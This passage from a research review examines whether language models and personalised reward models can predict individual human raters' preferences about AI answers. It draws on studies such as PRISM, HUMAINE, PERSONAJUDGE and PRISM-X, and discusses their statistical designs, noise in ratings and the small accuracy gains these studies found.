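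*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) fits one function to describe how human evaluators score things and another to describe how a language model scores them, then calculates the expected squared difference between their outputs. Fitting a separate function for each rater would measure the distance between that rater and the model, but it would need many answers per person.

The model then predicts each rater's answers to the accuracy items from a persona that includes none of those answers. Resemblance is measured on separate items because a rater's answers contain noise. If film 1 were used for both measures, and A gave it an unusually high score because of a good mood, a model that also rated it highly would seem to resemble A more. The same score would also make a projecting model look more accurate. A similar problem arose in the study of human predictors' pull towards their own taste,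 because two measures shared the target's rating.

Separate items don't solve the problem of inconsistent raters. Suppose the stable tastes of two people correlate equally with the model's taste, at 0.30, and equally with its predictions, also at 0.30. One person has a retest reliability of 0.8 and the other 0.4. Noise reduces both measured correlations to about 0.27 for the consistent person and 0.19 for the inconsistent one. Across many such raters, resemblance would appear to improve accuracy although it had no effect. The analysis therefore has to control for each rater's consistency, and for typicality too:

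accuracy on one part = a + b × resemblance + d × typicality + e × consistency + error

A rater's typicality is how closely their answers follow the average of the other raters' answers. The researcher runs the regression once for each part of the three-part split, and the coefficient b means something different each time.

For the general part, the researcher scores the model's item means against each rater's answers. A positive b would suggest that the model's predictions for the average person lean towards its own taste, which makes them more accurate for people who share that taste. This pattern, which appears in the first film example, can arise without any knowledge of individuals.

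Testing the stereotype part requires many groups, because the model predicts the same group deviation for everyone in a group. Thousands of raters in two age groups therefore provide only two independent comparisons. If b is positive across many groups, the model estimates group differences better for groups that are more like it.

For the individual part, the researcher subtracts the model's own item means and its predicted group deviations from its predictions. A positive b would then mean that the model distinguishes better among people who resemble it. Selective projection could produce this result, so the researcher should also check whether the model succeeds on items where its own answer matches the human average. Projection would produce no deviation on those items, so any success there must have another source.

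Individual scores based on a few dozen items are very noisy. One regression over all the raters' answers makes better use of the data:

centred prediction = t × deviation + k × deviation × resemblance + other terms + error

k shows whether the truth slope gets steeper as resemblance increases. The other terms should include the same interactions for typicality and consistency. They should also include the model's own deviation multiplied by resemblance, which captures selective projection.

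The model may project a taste other than the default assistant's, so the researcher also has to decide whose taste to check for. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, simple statistical models that read a language model's internal activity, to predict what the model prefers while playing one persona. It then applied each probe while the model played a different persona. In 28 of 30 pairings, the probe's predictions were closer to the preferences of the persona it was trained on than to the default assistant's. A predictor trained on particular people's ratings might lean towards those people in the same way, so a test of such a predictor should also measure each rater's resemblance to them.

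Twin-2K-500 already has most of what this test requires, including a second round of answers. A researcher would only need to add the model's own answers, which are cheap to collect. The main limitation is the number of questions. Each participant answered 37 in Ahn and colleagues' main analysis, so each half of the test would have fewer than 20.

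## Can models predict which AI answers a particular rater will prefer?

Developers usually train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores answers as people would, and use the same one for all users. Several recent studies test whether giving the reward model information about an individual rater improves its predictions.

### How ratings become a reward model

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, explain that a reward model usually learns from people's choices between two answers to the same question. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into the chance that someone prefers one answer to the other:

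chance of preferring X to Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If 70 out of 100 people choose a long answer over a short one, the best-fitting score gap is 0.85, because 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.85) is 0.70.

A 70–30 split in favor of long answers could mean that 70 out of 100 people firmly prefer long answers and 30 firmly prefer short ones. It could also mean that all 100 people have the same slight preference, and each would choose the long answer seven times out of ten. A pooled model predicts the long answer for everyone and is right 70% of the time in both cases. Knowing each person's taste would raise the accuracy to 100% in the first case but add nothing in the second.

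A reward model trained on pooled ratings receives the question and the answer but no information about the rater, so it mostly learns what raters prefer in general. But Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different tastes may ask different questions, so the model can still learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like.

### How much do raters agree about an answer?

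Broukhim and colleagues measured agreement on 100 questions from PRISM, each with two AI answers. Ninety-four participants rated the answers from 1 to 100. Some read them, while others heard a computer voice read them aloud. Each answer received about nine ratings in each format.

The researchers calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in single ratings that comes from raters agreeing on how the answers differ. It was only 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. The rest comes from differences in how harshly people rate, individual taste and noise. Averaging about nine people's ratings raised the figures to 0.74 and 0.81.

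The readers and the listeners preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 questions, about as often as coin tosses would match. Noise explains some of this disagreement, but the effect of the format also varied more between questions than chance would explain. A reward model trained on ratings of text may therefore poorly predict preferences between spoken answers, even for the same person.

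Raters agreed more when one answer was clearly better. Broukhim and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the answers. When its ratings of the two answers were furthest apart, a single human rater preferred the same answer as the whole group for 76% to 78% of the questions. When they were closest, this fell to 49% to 52%. Information about the rater could improve predictions most on these close pairs, if the disagreement reflects taste and not noise.

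### Do groups prefer different chatbots?

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, studied group differences on a much larger scale. Their project, called HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant chatted with two anonymous models at once, then said which was better or declared a tie. The analysis extends the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for ties and for the rater's groups:

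advantage of X over Y = (skill of X − skill of Y) + (group adjustments for X − group adjustments for Y) ÷ √3

The group adjustments add up how much better or worse a model does with people of the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect on the same scale as the effect of a single attribute. The formula covers general and group preferences but has no term for the rater's individual preferences.

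Model rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the same age groups in Britain, it ranked second and tenth.

Ranks can make such differences look larger than they are. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in score could move one of them several places. The groups also had a lot in common, and the analysis gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a 95.6% chance of being the best model overall. Petrova and colleagues did not test how well a person's age predicts that person's choices.

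### Predicting a rater from a few examples

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict each rater's choices from examples of that rater's earlier ones. They recruited 32 trained raters to compare pairs of AI answers. Twenty-one judged which answer was more harmless and 21 judged which was more helpful, with ten doing both. Each rater made 100 judgements per task, choosing either answer or "neutral". The researchers drew examples from 40 of each 100 judgements and tested the predictions on the other 60.

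The PERSONAJUDGE method makes each prediction in two steps. A language model is first given one to eight of the rater's earlier judgements and predicts whether the rater will have a preference or stay neutral. If it predicts a preference, it is then given examples in which the rater preferred one answer, and predicts which answer the rater will choose.

He and colleagues tested 64 settings, combining four language models, four numbers of examples and four kinds of example. Some examples included the explanation the rater gave aloud while watching a replay of the judgement. Others included a log of the rater's clicks and reading times.

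| Predictor | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Language model without examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| PERSONAJUDGE, average of all settings | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| PERSONAJUDGE, recommended setting | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The recommended setting uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the rater's explanations. Across all settings, explanations raised accuracy by 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness compared with judgements alone. Click logs lowered it. Average accuracy per rater ranged from 37.5% to 56.5% on harmlessness and from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness.

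The researchers tested whether the examples gave the model information about the particular rater by replacing them with other raters' examples. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the examples carry some information about the rater, though some of it may be about the rater's group.

However, PERSONAJUDGE did not reliably beat the much simpler method of always guessing each rater's most frequent label. It scored 1.9 points lower than this method on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. The simpler method can easily predict a rater who says "neutral" most of the time, but it doesn't show which answers that rater likes.

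The design may have disadvantaged PERSONAJUDGE in this comparison. Whenever possible, the first step used equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral examples, which hid how often the rater chose neutral. Telling the model the rater's label frequencies as well might give better predictions than either method alone.

The recommended setting probably beat always guessing the most frequent label. If the reported differences were measured from the average of all settings, that method scored about 50% on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness, which is 8 or 9 points below the recommended setting. But the researchers picked that setting after comparing all 64 on the same test judgements, so its advantage may partly be luck.

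He and colleagues also looked at judgements where a rater disagreed with the majority, which were 20% to 23% of the total. PERSONAJUDGE got about 36% of these right, while random guessing would get 33%. On its own, this is weak evidence of individual accuracy, although they count it as evidence because a predictor of the majority view would get none right. Raters who often disagreed with the others were harder to predict in both tasks, so the method worked worst for the people whose preferences a pooled model is most likely to miss.

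### Adding personal information to a pooled model

PRISM has many more raters, but almost every answer was rated by only one of them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) addresses this by describing answers by features that recur across conversations, such as length, lists and refusals. A pooled model can then estimate how much people in general reward a feature, and a personal model can estimate how much one rater does.

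The analysis covered 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 participants and compared only answers to the same question. Participants rewarded length most. An answer that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, other things being equal. Lists and headings raised scores by 1.9 points, and refusals or disclaimers lowered them by 2.1.

A simple pooled model ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly using these features, along with the name of the AI model that wrote each answer and the answer's position on the screen. Chen and colleagues then added one kind of personal information at a time. The table shows some of the results and the gain from a better pooled model.

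| Change to the simple pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add the rater's written comments from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add the rater's liking for particular AI models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add personal weights for the features | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Add how important the rater says seven qualities are | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
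| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Use a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs of answers, while the better pooled model gains one in about 90. That model combines many small decision trees, so it can learn that a feature matters more in some answers than in others, and it trains on pairs of answers instead of separate ratings. The researchers tested 12 kinds of information without correcting for the number of tests, so even the gain from written comments could be due to chance.

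Adding personal information can lower accuracy because the model has to estimate many extra effects from limited data and fits some chance patterns. This probably explains why adding demographics reduced accuracy here even though HUMAINE found real differences between age groups.

These tests let the model learn from all of a rater's other conversations, including later ones, which a real assistant wouldn't have. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a forward-only test, in which the model could use personal information only from the rater's earlier conversations. Most changes in accuracy were again too small to distinguish from zero. With five or more earlier conversations, using the rater's liking for particular AI models raised accuracy by 0.32 points, but the interval runs from −0.17 to 0.79. Accuracy did not clearly improve as the history got longer, but nobody had more than seven conversations,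 so the test can't show whether fifty would help.

### Real differences that are hard to measure

Although the gains are small, Chen and colleagues estimate that people differ substantially in how much they reward length. The average weight on length is 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people, both measured relative to the spread of a person's ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal.

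But the researchers couldn't tell which participants those were. They randomly split each participant's conversations into two halves and estimated the person's weights from each half. For length, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02. When they simulated participants whose preferences were stable and differed by the estimated amount, the correlation was still only 0.04, so a few conversations per person aren't enough to measure even a stable preference.

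The simulation also roughly indicates how many conversations would be enough. If estimates from about three conversations correlate at r, estimates from k times as many should correlate at k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r). With r at 0.044, the correlation reaches 0.5 when k is about 22, or about 60 conversations. A regular chatbot user might have that many in a few months, but few people rate up to four answers each time.

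Asking people what they want could be quicker, but how well it works depends on the question. When PRISM participants rated the importance of seven qualities, factuality and helpfulness both averaged about 89 out of 100, so these ratings do little to tell people apart. Still, people who rated a quality as more important gave higher ratings to AI models that other participants considered strong on it. A person's relative priorities didn't predict how much they rewarded length, which was not on the list, but people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations did reward length less.

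Other methods may predict preferences better from the same ratings. Kirk and colleagues say that one of them, PLUS by Nam and colleagues, transfers well to PRISM. It learns to write a text summary of each user. A larger gain would contradict Chen and colleagues' result only if the comparison used an equally strong pooled model, because improving a weak one can easily add more than a point without any personal information.

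### Do people prefer a model trained on their own ratings?

PRISM-X tested personalisation on the people it was meant for. The returning participants compared four versions of Llama, two of which Kirk and colleagues had trained on the original PRISM ratings:

| Model | Information it used | Chosen after the first answer | Rating compared with generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | All ratings, plus a numerical code learned from the participant's own | 31.8% | +5.8 |
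| Pooled | All ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | None from PRISM | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | A written profile of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Participants held conversations on four topics: anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. For each topic, they typed a question, chose the best of four models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and continued talking to all four. They then ranked the models and rated them from 0 to 100.

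The pooled model achieved three quarters of the personalised model's gain in ratings. The difference of 1.5 points was statistically significant, but the two models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first after the full conversation. The models also used slightly different training methods, so a cleaner test of personalisation would compare the personalised model with the same model using another participant's code.

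Some of the benefit came from length. The trained models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. After adjusting for length, the trained models still had an advantage over the generic model, but the prompted model was no longer significantly less likely to be chosen. The poor result for written profiles may not apply to the best current models, since the prompted models were small and the researchers did not optimise the prompts.

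### How well did simulated users predict the real ones?

GPT-4o simulated each PRISM-X participant using their demographics and what they had written about their values and wishes for AI. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations with the four models and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

GPT-4o identified the person's favourite model 40.1% of the time after reading the real conversations and 32.3% of the time after holding its own conversations. Random guessing would score 25%. Participants ranked the personalised model first about a third of the time, so GPT-4o with its own conversations probably did no better than if it had always named that model, which requires no knowledge of the person. GPT-4o did better with the real conversations, but it could have been recognising which answers were longer or more specific,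 since people in general preferred those. Running it again without the profile would show how much of its accuracy depended on knowing the person.

The order in which the models were listed also affected the simulated users' rankings. Simulated users that held their own conversations ranked the first model listed as the best in 44.9% of cases and the last in 7.2%. Real participants showed only a slight preference for the last position. Since the researchers randomised the order separately for real and simulated users, this bias can only have lowered accuracy. Averaging the predictions over several orders would reduce the bias.

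Simulated users also tended towards general debates, such as remote work and universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. A personalised model that does well with simulated users may therefore have had little exposure to the subjects real people want to discuss.

### Why are the gains so small?

Noise is certainly part of the explanation. PRISM-X participants rated and ranked the same four models in the same session, yet their highest-rated model was their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. If people's favourites are this inconsistent within one session, many of their choices will be unpredictable however much information a model has about them. The small number of ratings per person is another part of the explanation, as the simulation of length preferences shows.

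The answers may also give raters little reason to disagree. About 13% of the PRISM answers that Chen and colleagues analysed stop mid-sentence because of a length limit, and presumably few people like that. A pooled model can predict a preference for complete answers without any information about the rater. HUMAINE participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, so in most ordinary conversations they had nothing to disagree about on those qualities.

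Finally, people may differ more in how strongly they prefer an answer than in which answer they prefer. If 91% of people like longer answers to some extent, a personal weight on length will rarely reverse a prediction based on length alone. It would mainly change how confident the prediction is, which pairwise accuracy does not measure. Chen and colleagues found that personal weights slightly reduced the squared error of predicted ratings but did not improve the ordering of answers.

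Existing datasets can't show how much each explanation contributes. PRISM has almost no answers that several people rated. Broukhim and colleagues had about nine raters for each answer, and He and colleagues had three for each pair of answers, but neither team asked people to judge the same answers again. In a better dataset, many people would rate the same few hundred answers, and rate some of them again after a few weeks. It would include pairs that independent judges consider equally good but that differ in length, tone or format.

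| Result in such a dataset | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Raters' deviations are large but change on the second occasion | Noisy ratings |
| Deviations are stable, and accuracy keeps rising with more ratings per person | Too few ratings |
| Personal information helps on equally good pairs but hardly at all on others | Answers that differ mainly in quality |
| Deviations are small even on equally good pairs | Little real disagreement |

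If deviations were large and stable but accuracy stopped improving after a few dozen ratings per person, the prediction method would be at fault.
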